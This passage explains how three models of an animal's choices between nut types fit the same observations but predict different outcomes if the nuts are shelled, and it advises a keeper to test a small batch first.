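The intended use determines how much it matters which model is right. To predict more choices in the same two conditions, a keeper could use any of the three models that fit. But the keeper might want to shell the nuts so that A takes only 2 seconds to handle, the same as B. The environmental model predicts that the animal would then take A 96% of the time in the rich condition. The model with a fixed habit of taking B whenever C is around still predicts 39%. The hunger model makes no prediction until someone explains why a well-fed animal prefers B. Because the models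 disagree, the keeper should try a few dozen shelled nuts before shelling a winter's supply.
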